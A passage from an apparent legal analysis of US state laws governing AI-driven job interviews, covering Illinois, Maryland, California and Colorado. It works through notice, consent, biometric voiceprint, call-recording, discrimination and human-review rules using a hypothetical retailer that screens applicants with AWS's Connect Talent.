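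A later statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Civil Rights Safeguard Act*, partly settles this. From 1 June 2027, it will prohibit any hiring method with a discriminatory effect, with or without AI, unless the employer can establish the federal defence that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, an applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, without having to show, as the federal test requires, that the employer refused to adopt it. The Act expands liability for discriminatory effects at a time when the federal government is trying to retreat from it.

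House Bill 3773 also prohibits using ZIP codes "as a proxy for protected classes". Chicago's neighbourhoods are heavily segregated by race, so software that favours some ZIP codes can favour one racial group without any data on race. *Cervantes law will protect workers from discriminatory use of AI*, a statement from the bill's Senate sponsor, describes this as a ban on considering ZIP codes at all, but the bill's text is narrower. A retailer that used them to estimate whether someone could reach a 6 a.m. shift could argue that it was measuring travel time. But if this excluded mostly Black applicants, it might still violate the ban on discriminatory effects. AWS does not list home addresses among the things Connect Talent scores, so the risk is greater in any software the retailer uses to filter applications before the interview.

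Anyone who believes an employer has violated the Illinois Human Rights Act can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and can also take the case to a state circuit court. The Video Interview Act lacks a similar route to a remedy, since its text names no penalty and no agency to enforce its consent rules.

### Notice to "an employee" and the postponed rules

House Bill 3773 makes it a violation to use AI for these purposes without giving notice to "an employee". It is unclear whether this includes someone who is only applying for a job. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* lists people who work for pay, apprentices and applicants for apprenticeships in its definition of "employee", but not other applicants. The Human Rights Act's rules on pregnancy refer to "a job applicant or employee", so the legislature has named applicants explicitly when it wanted to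 include them. The ban on discriminatory effects also refers to "employees" and raises the same question.

The better reading probably includes applicants. The amendment expressly covers recruitment and hiring, and a notice about hiring software would serve little purpose if only existing employees received it. An employer could reply that existing staff also apply for new posts, but the legislature seems unlikely to have written the law mainly for them. From June 2027, the Civil Rights Safeguard Act avoids the problem, at least for discriminatory effects, by protecting "individuals".

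The Department of Human Rights published detailed proposed rules on notice on 15 May 2026, but postponed them on 2 June, eight days before the public hearing. Ogletree Deakins (2026), a law firm, quotes the department's explanation that it needed "continued collaboration with other state agencies". In late August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described the rulemaking as postponed, and the department appears not to have set a new date since. The statutory duty to give notice remains in force (Seyfarth, *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules*, 2026), so the retailer must comply without official instructions on how to do so.

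The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026) is still the best available guide to what the state may eventually require. It would require notice to "prospective employees" whenever an AI system's output "influences or facilitates" a decision. This threshold is much lower than New York's "substantially assist", and a recruiter who gave the scores only 10 per cent of the weight would still have to give notice. The draft's examples include analysing word choice or voice in online interviews and interview transcripts, which would cover Connect Talent whether it scores the sound or only the text.

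Applicants would get the notice in the job advertisement. It would have to identify the product, its developer and vendor, the decision it affects, its purpose, the data it uses, the types of job and a contact person, and explain how to request an accommodation. A retailer might write: "We use Amazon Connect Talent, made and supplied by Amazon Web Services, to interview and score applicants for shop jobs. It records your voice and analyses your answers. Call our hiring office with questions or to request an accommodation." This notice would tell applicants more than many people now learn before an AI interview, but it leaves out the scoring criteria. The draft also would not give applicants a right to see their scores or refuse the software.

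The retailer would also have to put the notice on its website, in its staff handbook and where it normally posts notices on its premises, in the languages its workforce commonly speaks. It would have to keep copies of the notice and records of its AI use for three years. The draft would also raise the minimum time for keeping application materials from one year to three, which would help an applicant who took time to find a lawyer.

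The draft also treats a third party as an employer if it acts for an employer and exercises control over its hiring. Seyfarth thinks this could include technology vendors, depending on how much control they have. AWS would presumably argue that the retailer approves the interview plan and chooses whom to advance. The retailer could answer that AWS's software wrote the plan, asked the questions and graded the replies.

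### When a recorded voice becomes a voiceprint

The Biometric Information Privacy Act, which Illinois passed in 2008, regulates the collection of body measurements that can identify a person. The act's definitions section, *740 ILCS 14/10*, lists voiceprints, fingerprints and face scans among them but does not define "voiceprint". AWS's statement about human decisions does not affect whether the law applies, because a company's duties begin when it collects the data, even if no recruiter sees it.

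The Act covers voiceprints, which software makes by reducing speech to a set of numbers that reflect stable features of the speaker's voice, such as the resonance of the throat and mouth. If the same person speaks again later, the software gets similar numbers and can match them. The Act does not cover a recording alone, although other laws, such as California's call-recording law, can require consent for one. It also does not cover a transcript, because anyone could have spoken the words.

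Some kinds of processing are harder to classify. Software that grades an applicant's confidence might measure the pitch, speed and pauses of their voice, but average pitch is not enough to identify one person among 400. Another program might separate the applicant's voice from a child's in the background by calculating a numerical profile of each speaker, then discard both profiles a few seconds later. A claimant would argue that the company had still collected a voiceprint, and the company would reply that it never identified anyone.

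To decide whether the Act applies to Connect Talent, the retailer would need answers to several questions:

- Does the software calculate anything from the audio that could tell one speaker from another, even for a moment?
- Does it keep the result or attach it to the applicant's record?
- Does it compare voices, for instance to check that the same person took the interview and the skills assessment?
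- Does AWS make such measurements later, when it uses recordings to improve the product?
- Which company holds the results?

The Act very likely does not apply if the software only transcribes the speech and scores the text, and AWS makes no speaker profiles afterwards, but it almost certainly applies if the software compares voices to catch impostors. AWS has not published enough to tell which description is closer. AWS's *Amazon Connect now provides the ability to record audio during IVR* (2024) confirms that the wider Connect platform can store recordings and transcripts of automated calls, but a company can store both without making a voiceprint.

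A company that collects voiceprints must have a public policy on how long it keeps them and when it destroys them. Before collecting one, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. Since August 2024 an electronic signature has been enough, so an applicant can sign on a phone.

Individuals can sue under this law and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that every scan of a worker's fingerprint was a separate violation. The legislature responded the next year by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method, as Illinois Lawyer Now's *Illinois BIPA Reform Reduces Potential Liability for Collecting or Sharing Biometric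 Data* (2024) explains. If all 400 applicants had a valid claim against the retailer, it would owe them $400,000 for negligence or $2 million for recklessness. Those amounts would be ten times as high if each applicant's ten answers counted as separate violations.

The Act applies to any private company that collects the data, so applicants could sue AWS as well as the retailer, whatever AWS's contract says about who must obtain consent. AWS might argue that it processed the audio in Virginia or Oregon, where it hosts the product, and that Illinois law does not apply there.

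### The case against HireVue

In January 2022 a group of applicants sued HireVue, whose platform employers used for video interviews. The complaint in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* focused on faces, alleging that HireVue measured facial geometry and that facial expressions could make up 29 per cent of an applicant's score. HireVue answered that it had collected no visual data in nine of the ten interviews in the complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022).

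In February 2024 the federal court in Chicago let most of the claims proceed, as Epstein Becker Green's *Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video Interview Platform* describes. The applicants' later, revised complaint covered voices as well as faces, and in November 2025 the judge refused to dismiss it. Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reported that the three remaining applicants dropped the case two months later by agreement with HireVue.

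The rulings show that a vendor can face years of litigation under this law, but they don't establish that HireVue collected a voiceprint. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The case ended before a court had to examine the software. HireVue's defence about missing visual data would not help AWS, because every Connect Talent interview includes speech.

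### Maryland's waiver for facial recognition

Maryland's law would not apply to the retailer's interviews. *Maryland Code, Labor and Employment § 3-717* (FindLaw) bars employers from using a facial recognition service to create a facial template during a job interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. The waiver must state the applicant's name, the date, that the applicant consents, and "whether the applicant read the consent waiver". A signed waiver stating that the applicant had not read it would seem to satisfy this wording.

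Maryland's definitions exclude voices. Counsel Stack's *Md. Code Ann., Labor and Employment § 3-717* defines a "facial template" as a machine-readable pattern of facial features that a facial recognition service extracts from images. Companies must use the service to recognise or persistently track people. Software that rated smiles on video without identifying or tracking anyone might therefore fall outside the law, while an Illinois employer would need the applicant's consent to use the same software under the Video Interview Act.

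Maryland passed this law in 2020, when critics of AI interviews worried mainly about software that analysed faces. Vendors have since turned to voice and text. Because the law covers only faces, it doesn't protect a Maryland applicant who talks to Connect Talent, though general discrimination law still applies to the scores.

### Consent when refusal may end the application

Both states rely on consent for at least some uses of this technology, but an applicant who needs a job by December has little room to refuse. The Illinois Video Interview Act prohibits AI evaluation without consent, but it doesn't require the employer to offer another kind of interview, so the retailer could stop considering anyone who refuses. The biometric law even recognises a release that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", according to the Illinois General Assembly. Applicants aren't employees yet,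 so the retailer would need their informed written consent or electronic signature, but that law doesn't require it to keep considering those who refuse.

Vendors have made this easy to administer. Ribbon, which sells an AI interviewer, says employers can put a consent screen before the interview and require candidates to accept its text. This gives the employer a record of who agreed, but doesn't show how many would have agreed if they had been offered an interview with a person on the same terms.

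Consent does some good even when refusing means losing the chance of a job. It tells applicants what is about to happen, lets them request an accommodation, and commits the employer to a description that they can later hold it to. Employers can also reply that they have always set conditions, such as a maths test or a trial shift, and that an applicant's agreement to these still counts even though refusing would rule them out. But a voiceprint, unlike a maths test, leaves the company with a measurement of the applicant's body that, unlike a password, can't be changed if it is stolen.

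The stronger reply is that the retailer can offer an alternative. If 20 of the 400 applicants declined the software, a recruiter could ask them the same questions by telephone, which would take five hours at 15 minutes per call. If 100 declined, the calls would take 25 hours, a substantial amount of time but less than the software saves on the other 300. Ashby's *AI Notetaker* documents a milder version for interviews conducted by people, in which candidates can state whether they consent to recording when they book.

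The alternative has to give people a similar chance of being hired. Suppose the AI interviews are available tonight, the telephone calls start next week, and the retailer fills its shifts as it goes. People who refused the AI interview could choose only from the shifts that were left. They might also appear at the bottom of the recruiter's list because they had no score. To avoid this, the retailer could hold places open until it had finished the calls, grade all answers against the same criteria, and not tell the recruiter why the format differed. Neither Illinois nor Maryland requires these steps, so the value of consent depends largely on how the employer treats people who refuse.

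An applicant who consents to an AI interview can still bring a discrimination claim under the Human Rights Act. The European Union bans most emotion recognition at work even if the worker consents.

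## California: discrimination rules, privacy rights and recorded calls

California has no law specifically on AI interviews, but three sets of more general laws apply to them. The state's discrimination rules cover any software that helps an employer choose staff. Its privacy rules give applicants rights over automated decisions, but only when people are too little involved in making those decisions. Its Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 requires consent before a company records a private conversation or lets an outsider listen in. AWS's statement that recruiters make the final decision matters mainly for the privacy rules, because it could determine whether most of the duties under them apply. Suppose the retailer is now hiring for shops in Los Angeles, and its 400 applicants all live in California.

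### Discrimination rules for software that "facilitates" a decision

The Civil Rights Council writes the regulations under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, California's main law on job discrimination. Its rules on hiring software took effect on 1 October 2025. *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) presents them as clarifying how existing law applies to AI. According to Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*, the rules cover employers with at least five employees, counting seasonal workers, if at least one employee is in California.

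The rules prohibit discrimination through an automated-decision system. Fisher Phillips' *California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination Rules for Automated Decision Systems* quotes the definition, which covers any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit, such as a job, or "facilitates human decision making" about one. Software can facilitate a decision without dominating it, so a recruiter who reads all 400 transcripts and gives the score only half the weight is still using an automated-decision system in California. The same approach probably puts the retailer outside New York's audit law.

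The regulations' examples include analysing facial expressions, word choice or voice in online interviews, so they cover Connect Talent whether it grades the transcript or the audio. The California Civil Rights Council (2024) said in its original proposal that, according to experts, employers commonly use such tools at every stage of hiring, including to make recommendations based on interviews.

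Foley & Lardner's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI* quotes a further warning in the regulations that a system which analyses tone of voice may discriminate by race, national origin, gender or disability. Under the state's older, stricter rules on national origin, an employer may not reject someone for an accent unless it can show that the accent would materially interfere with the job. If the retailer's fluency criterion lowered a Salvadoran applicant's score, and customers would have understood the applicant easily, the retailer would have trouble defending that score.

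### AWS as the employer's agent

An applicant may be able to sue AWS as well as the retailer. The regulations define an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, directly or indirectly, in a function that employers traditionally perform, and they treat the agent as an employer. These functions include recruitment and screening, even when software does the work. The California Supreme Court had already ruled in 2023, in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable for regulated activities it carries out as an employer's agent. The defendant had allegedly asked job applicants intrusive health questions during medical screenings.

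The regulations don't specify how much of the work a vendor must do to become an agent, so a court would have to decide whether AWS is one. AWS could argue that it only supplies software, which the retailer sets up and runs. The maker of a spreadsheet program doesn't become an agent when a manager ranks applicants in a spreadsheet. But Connect Talent drafts the questions, holds the conversation and grades the answers, which is most of what a human interviewer does. A federal judge has let a similar argument for treating a vendor as an agent proceed under federal law against Workday.

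### Accommodation and questions about health

Under the regulations, an employer may have to accommodate applicants whose disability would put them at a disadvantage with such a system. The retailer could offer an applicant with a stutter written questions or a call with a recruiter.

The rules also cover medical and psychological inquiries made by software, according to the law firm Reed Smith. California employers generally may not ask about a disability before they make a job offer, and an agent that improvises its questions is a particular risk. If an applicant explains a gap in employment by saying "I was ill for a while", and the agent asks for more detail as it might after any vague reply, the retailer may have made an unlawful inquiry. A trained interviewer would have avoided the question. AWS may have blocked such questions, but the retailer should check before the first interview.

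### Four years of records, and the value of a bias test

Employers must keep automated-decision data, applications and selection criteria for at least four years, according to Akin's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). For Connect Talent, these records probably include the transcripts, the scores and their stated reasons, the interview plan the recruiter approved, and perhaps the recordings. Applicants have three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, so the evidence should still exist when they do. The retailer would need its own copies if AWS withdrew Connect Talent, which is a preview product.

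California's regulations make "evidence, or the lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing" relevant to a discrimination claim, according to the clause quoted by Foley & Lardner. The test's quality, recency and scope, its results and the employer's response to them are also relevant. The regulations do not require testing, although *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a requirement. If a retailer never tests its software, an applicant's lawyer can still use that omission against the retailer. Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025) points out that evidence of testing can also support an employer's defence.

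Suppose the retailer checks the first 100 scores and finds that women score much lower than men. It traces the gap to the fluency criterion, removes the criterion and has the software score everyone again. If a woman later sues over a different criterion, the retailer can show that it looked for bias and acted on what it found. If it had found the gap and kept using the scores anyway, the same test would help her case.

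The legal effect of a good bias test is less clear. An employer's intentions are not a defence to a disparate-impact claim, so careful testing can't excuse an unjustified disparity that remains. The test might help show that the score was related to the job, or that no fairer method would have worked as well. It might also persuade a jury not to award punitive damages. A New York bias audit would be some evidence, except on age and disability, which it doesn't cover. The federal government's retreat from disparate impact doesn't change this, because California's rules rest on a state statute.

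### The human-involvement test in the privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency writes and helps enforce the regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which has fully protected job applicants since 2023. The Act applies to for-profit businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, which the state adjusts for inflation, and to some smaller ones that deal heavily in personal data. A retailer that hires 100 people for one winter very likely qualifies.

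The Act called for rules on automated decisions by July 2020, as the law firm Littler notes, but the agency did not finish them until 2025. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on notice, opt-out and access. A retailer hiring for Christmas 2026 will therefore finish most of its interviews before these duties begin, but they will cover applicants the following winter.

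The rules apply to automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that a business uses for a significant decision about someone, which includes hiring. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition, under which ADMT must "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". "Substantially" suggests a matter of degree, but the regulations give the phrase a narrow meaning: the business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a person's part to count as involvement, that person must:

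- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter meets the test if they read all 400 transcripts, understand what the scores measure and can advance a low scorer. The retailer is then not using ADMT, so the duties on notice, opt-out and access do not apply. Provided that the recruiter's review is genuine, this is true whatever weight the score has, even 90 per cent, whereas in New York a retailer that gives the score 51 per cent of the weight needs an audit.

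A recruiter who reads only the scores very probably does not meet the test. The retailer could argue that the scores are the output, that the recruiter reviewed them and that no other information was relevant. But the transcript contains the answers that the software graded, so it is almost certainly relevant to whether the scores are right. Sorting the scores from high to low also involves little analysis.

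Many recruiters will do something in between, such as reading the top 150 transcripts and rejecting the other 250 applicants by score. The retailer has then made 250 decisions without human involvement. It can't know before the interviews who those 250 will be, so it has to notify all 400.

A recruiter who reads every transcript carefully can still lack the authority to change the result, for example when a manager has told them to advance the 100 highest scorers.

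| How the recruiter works | Civil Rights Council rules | ADMT rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every transcript and may depart from the scores | Apply | Probably don't apply |
| Reads every transcript but must follow the scores | Apply | Apply |
| Reads the top 150 and rejects the rest by score | Apply | Apply, at least to the other 250 |
| Reads only the scores | Apply | Very probably apply |

The agency first proposed a much broader rule. Its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a primary factor. Under that draft, a recruiter who read every transcript but relied mainly on the score would have been using ADMT. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, complains that the agency narrowed its rules to reduce costs for business, even though voters gave it broad authority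 over automated decisions in a 2020 ballot measure. The group concedes that Californians still get more protection than people in most states.

The criticism is partly valid in hiring, because a score can influence even a recruiter who reads everything. But the final test still encourages careful reading, since the retailer can avoid these duties only if someone considers each application and is free to disagree with the software.

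The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed the term "artificial intelligence" from the rules. One commenter feared that companies would claim an exemption by calling their software AI. The agency replied that whether the regulations apply depends on what the technology does with personal information, so they can cover AI without naming it.

### Notice, opt-out and access to the logic

If the retailer uses ADMT, it must give applicants a notice before it collects the information that the software will process. The interview invitation would be a natural place for it. The notice must describe in plain language what the retailer uses the technology for, what kinds of personal information affect the output, and how the retailer uses that output in its decision. It must also explain the rights to opt out and to get access, and how the retailer decides about people who opt out. "To score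 your answers and choose whom to invite to a second interview" would be a much better statement of purpose than "to improve our hiring process", which would be too vague.

Employers can often use exceptions to the right to opt out in hiring. The retailer need not offer an opt-out if it uses the software solely to assess people's ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. AWS publishes no validation data or bias test results, so the retailer would need other evidence that it meets these conditions. An assessment of general "logic" might also be hard to justify for a job stacking shelves.

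The retailer can instead let applicants appeal to a person who understands the output and has the authority to overturn the decision. This may take less staff time than trying to avoid the rules. At five minutes each, the 250 unread transcripts would take about 21 hours to read. If one in ten of the 300 rejected applicants appealed, and each appeal took 15 minutes, the appeals would take seven and a half hours. The retailer would also have to answer access requests, but many employers may still prefer to let the software screen people out and reconsider only those who object. This leaves it to applicants to challenge the decisions, and those who appeal will not necessarily be those who were wrongly rejected.

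When applicants request access, the employer must explain the logic the software applied to their information, the outcome, and how the employer used the software's output to reach it. For an applicant who scored 62, a useful answer would name the competencies assessed, explain what lowered the score and disclose that the recruiter read only the transcripts of people who scored above 70. Giving the score alone would not be enough. The retailer may withhold trade secrets, which could lead to disputes over how much of AWS's scoring method it must reveal.

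Applicants have some rights under the Act itself even if a recruiter has read their transcript carefully. They can ask a business for the personal information it holds about them, including its inferences about their abilities, and can ask it to correct mistakes. These rights should normally cover the recording, the transcript and the scores.

Applicants can also ask the retailer to delete their information. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), this right has until now covered only information a business collected directly from the person, but SB 923, a 2026 amendment, extends it to information the business collected about the person. The retailer could still refuse to delete interview records that the Civil Rights Council's rules require it to keep for four years, because the Act makes an exception for legal obligations.

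Individuals can't sue under the Act over a missing notice. The agency and the state's attorney general enforce it, with penalties of up to about $2,660 for each violation and about three times as much for intentional ones. If each of 400 missing notices counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be just over $1 million if the violations were unintentional.

### Risk assessments before the first interview

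The retailer must complete a risk assessment before it starts to use ADMT for hiring. This is a written comparison of what a business gains from processing personal information with the harm the processing might do to people's privacy. The duties on notice and access start in 2027, but this one applies to new projects before then, so a retailer that adopted Connect Talent in autumn 2026 should already have completed its assessment.

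The retailer may still have this duty even if a recruiter reads every transcript. The regulations separately require an assessment when a business uses automated processing to infer a job applicant's ability or performance from "systematic observation", which they define as methodical and regular or continuous observation. Audio recording is one of their examples. Software that records the whole conversation and grades it against fixed criteria is methodical, and the recording is continuous while it lasts. The retailer could argue that a single conversation of 10 to 20 minutes is not systematic, but doing the assessment is the more cautious choice.

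The retailer would have to consider harms such as discrimination and describe its safeguards, and it cannot do this well without knowing how the scoring works. The regulations require companies that supply ADMT for significant decisions to give their customers the facts needed for an assessment. A retailer therefore has a legal reason to ask for details AWS has not made public, including whether the software grades the sound of the voice. Applicants don't see the answers. The retailer sends the agency a summary and provides the full assessment only if the agency or the attorney general asks.

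### Consent to record, and who is listening

Section 632 of the Invasion of Privacy Act bars anyone from recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. Section 631, the wiretapping provision, bars outsiders from reading or listening to a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. People can sue for $5,000 per violation, or three times their actual losses if that is more. Four hundred applicants with one valid claim each could recover $2 million. The Act probably applies even though AWS's servers are in Virginia and Oregon. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied the state's consent rule to a brokerage that recorded calls with Californians from its office in Georgia.

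The retailer is a party to its own interviews, so it does not count as wiretapping them under section 631, though it still needs consent to record. AWS's position is more difficult because judges disagree about software suppliers. Some treat a supplier as an extension of its customer, like a tape recorder. Others treat it as an outsider if it could use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it never does.

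AWS has already been sued over recorded calls, in *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services, Inc* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. Andrea Gladstone, a Capital One customer, sued over the bank's use of Amazon Connect, the call-centre software from which Connect Talent takes its name. According to the National Law Review, she alleged that Amazon Connect recorded and analysed callers' voices and conversations, and that Amazon collected the content before giving it to the bank.

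On 2 July 2024 Judge Tana Lin refused to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Suit Advances Over Recorded Capital One Customer Calls* (2024) reports that she found it plausible that AWS had acted for its own purposes and not as a "mere tape recorder" for the bank. There appears to have been no public ruling since then on whether AWS broke the law, so the order establishes only that a claim like this can survive a motion to dismiss.

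Federal judges in California have since allowed similar claims against other suppliers. In February 2025, a court refused to dismiss *Ambriz v. Google*. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that the court asked whether Google was capable of using callers' data for its own benefit. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that Judge Susan Illston took the same approach in August to ConverseNow, whose AI assistant takes restaurant orders. The plaintiff had called Domino's Pizza, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). The judge let claims under both sections proceed.

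ConverseNow is the closest comparison to Connect Talent because its software could hold the conversation itself. AWS might argue that an applicant who knowingly talks to its agent can't complain of a hidden listener, but the applicant may think that only the retailer is on the other end. AWS has the right by default to use interview content to develop Connect Talent, so a claimant would not have to speculate about what AWS could do with the recordings. If the retailer had refused that use, this would help AWS if the judge considers what AWS actually does with the recordings, but perhaps less if the judge considers what it could do with them.

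Some of these suits fail. In February 2025 a federal court in California dismissed a case against Talkdesk, another supplier of call software, because conversations with clothing shops about opening hours and purchases were not private enough to support it, Inside Privacy reports. It would be easier to argue that a job interview is private, because in 20 minutes an applicant may talk about being sacked, an illness or childcare, and would reasonably expect only the employer to hear it.

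The retailer can avoid most of this risk by getting consent before the recording starts. The wording should name AWS, because an applicant who agrees to a recording by the retailer has not clearly agreed to let another company listen. The retailer could say, "Amazon Web Services' software will interview you for us. It will record and analyse what you say. Do you agree?" If AWS may also use the recording to improve its product, the retailer should disclose that too.

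In 2026, California's SB 690 ended private suits under this Act's pen-register and trap-and-trace provisions, according to WilmerHale. Those provisions cover data about a communication, such as the number dialled, rather than what people say, so an applicant whose interview was recorded without consent can still sue under sections 631 and 632.

### The 2026 bills left job applicants out

Labour leaders pressed Governor Gavin Newsom to sign eight AI bills in 2026 and warned that his decision would affect their support if he ran for president (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*). He signed only some of the bills, and none of the employment bills that became law gives applicants a right to notice or an appeal.

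The best known, SB 947 or the "No Robo Bosses Act", applies from 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision with other information or the underlying data, and the employee must get written notice. The statute defines an employee as a person whom an employer employs, so a shop assistant dismissed because of a score will have more protection than an applicant rejected because of one. The Act also leaves the privacy agency's ADMT rules in place for the businesses they cover.

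An earlier version, SB 7, would have required employers to give applicants written notice when they used AI in employment decisions, according to Ogletree Deakins. Newsom vetoed it in 2025, saying that it imposed "overly broad restrictions" on employers.

Newsom also signed AB 1883, which bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) again covers only people who already work for the employer. If the retailer used Connect Talent to choose a new supervisor and it judged enthusiasm from applicants' voices, the ban might protect a current shop assistant who applied but not an outside candidate, who would have to rely on the discrimination and privacy rules.

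AB 1018 would have covered hiring directly. Its last version, in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), applied to scores that "assist" a human decision, so it would have covered the retailer even if a recruiter read carefully before deciding. Rejected applicants would have received a description of the system's role within 30 days and a chance to appeal. The bill died when the Senate did not pass it before the session ended, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Its supporters would have to introduce a new bill in the next session, and Newsom's successor, who takes office in January 2027, would decide whether to sign it.

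## Colorado: notice, explanation and human review from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, employers in Colorado must tell applicants when software helps decide whether they get a job. They must also explain any rejection that the software influenced and, in many cases, have a person reconsider it. The state passed a more demanding law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect.

Suppose the retailer's winter jobs are now in Denver. The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, so it won't cover most of the hiring for Christmas 2026. But it will cover someone who interviews with Connect Talent in late December and is rejected in January. It also protects people from other states who apply for jobs in Colorado, so a commuter from Wyoming has the same rights as a Denver resident. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the law applies to organisations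 of any size, including non-profits.

### How Colorado replaced its 2024 law

Senate Bill 24-205 was the first comprehensive AI law in any US state. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, it required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included disparate impact as well as deliberate unequal treatment. The retailer would have needed a risk-management programme and a yearly written impact assessment covering what Connect Talent was for, what data it used and whom it might disadvantage.

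Governor Jared Polis signed that bill with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. In 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes two years and three legislative sessions of attempts to amend it. Sponsors introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May after votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

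The new Act drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk programmes, and instead requires employers to give notices and explanations, correct wrong data and offer human review. The National Law Review describes this as a "more targeted compliance model", not an end to AI regulation in Colorado. Supporters can add that a duty to send a notice within 30 days is clearer to employers than the duty of care, because nobody could be sure in advance how much care a court would consider reasonable.

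But the new Act no longer requires anyone to look for bias before it does harm. Each explanation goes to only one applicant, so if the retailer's fluency criterion lowered the scores of 60 women, each might learn why she scored badly but not that the same thing had happened to the other 59. An honest impact assessment might have found the pattern. Colorado's general discrimination law still applies to the scores, but someone has to notice the disparity first.

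### When a score "materially influences" a decision

Colorado and California both regulate automated decision-making technology (ADMT), but Colorado defines the term much more broadly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and generates output, such as a score, that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. Connect Talent clearly meets this definition, but the employer's duties begin only if the output also "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as whom to select for a job.

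Under that phrase, the output must be "a non-de minimis factor" in the decision, which ordinarily means more than a trivial one. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how the employer decides. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

A recruiter who sorts the 400 applicants by score and stops after finding 100 satisfies both parts, because the score is the only factor in most of the 300 rejections and limits whom the recruiter considers. A recruiter who reads the top 150 transcripts also satisfies both parts, at least for the 250 applicants whose transcripts nobody opens.

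Suppose instead that a recruiter reads and marks all 400 transcripts before looking at any scores. Because of the scores, the recruiter then rejects ten people who would otherwise have advanced. The scores make no difference to the other 290 rejections. One could read the second part of the definition as protecting only the ten, but the definition lists scoring as a way of affecting an outcome and ends by referring to how a decision "is made", so a court might find that the scores affected all 400 decisions. The retailer could identify the ten only if the recruiter had saved the original marks.

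### The attorney general's rules put the burden on the employer

The Act lets the state attorney general, Phil Weiser, whose office published draft rules on 11 August 2026, clarify "materially influence" by rule. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public to choose between a strict and a lenient standard for the first part of the definition. Under the strict standard, a score would be de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the lenient one, it could be de minimis if other information played a "significantly larger role".

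A recruiter might give the score 10 per cent of the weight and their own reading of the transcript 90 per cent. The strict standard would probably cover this use of the score, and the lenient one probably wouldn't. If the score had half the weight, both standards would cover it, since the recruiter's reading would count for no more than the score. The same equal weighting probably keeps the retailer out of New York's audit law and California's ADMT rules.

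Weiser's office chose the lenient standard in a revised draft on 6 October. The choice is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording, because a tenth of the decision about someone's job is not obviously trivial. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, welcomed the choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), but objected to a presumption that both standards shared. The rules would presume that a score had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the score and the decision was consistent with it.

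Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful recruiter and an accurate tool will often agree, and the recruiter would then have to prove that the agreement was a coincidence. Crenshaw describes the problem fairly, but somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and only the retailer knows how its recruiter worked. An applicant who had to prove the score's influence would usually have no evidence.

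At the hearing on 26 October, business groups asked Weiser for more time to comply, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules came out. Consumer groups complained that the rules were too lenient. EPIC, a privacy organisation, called the rules a positive step, but its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

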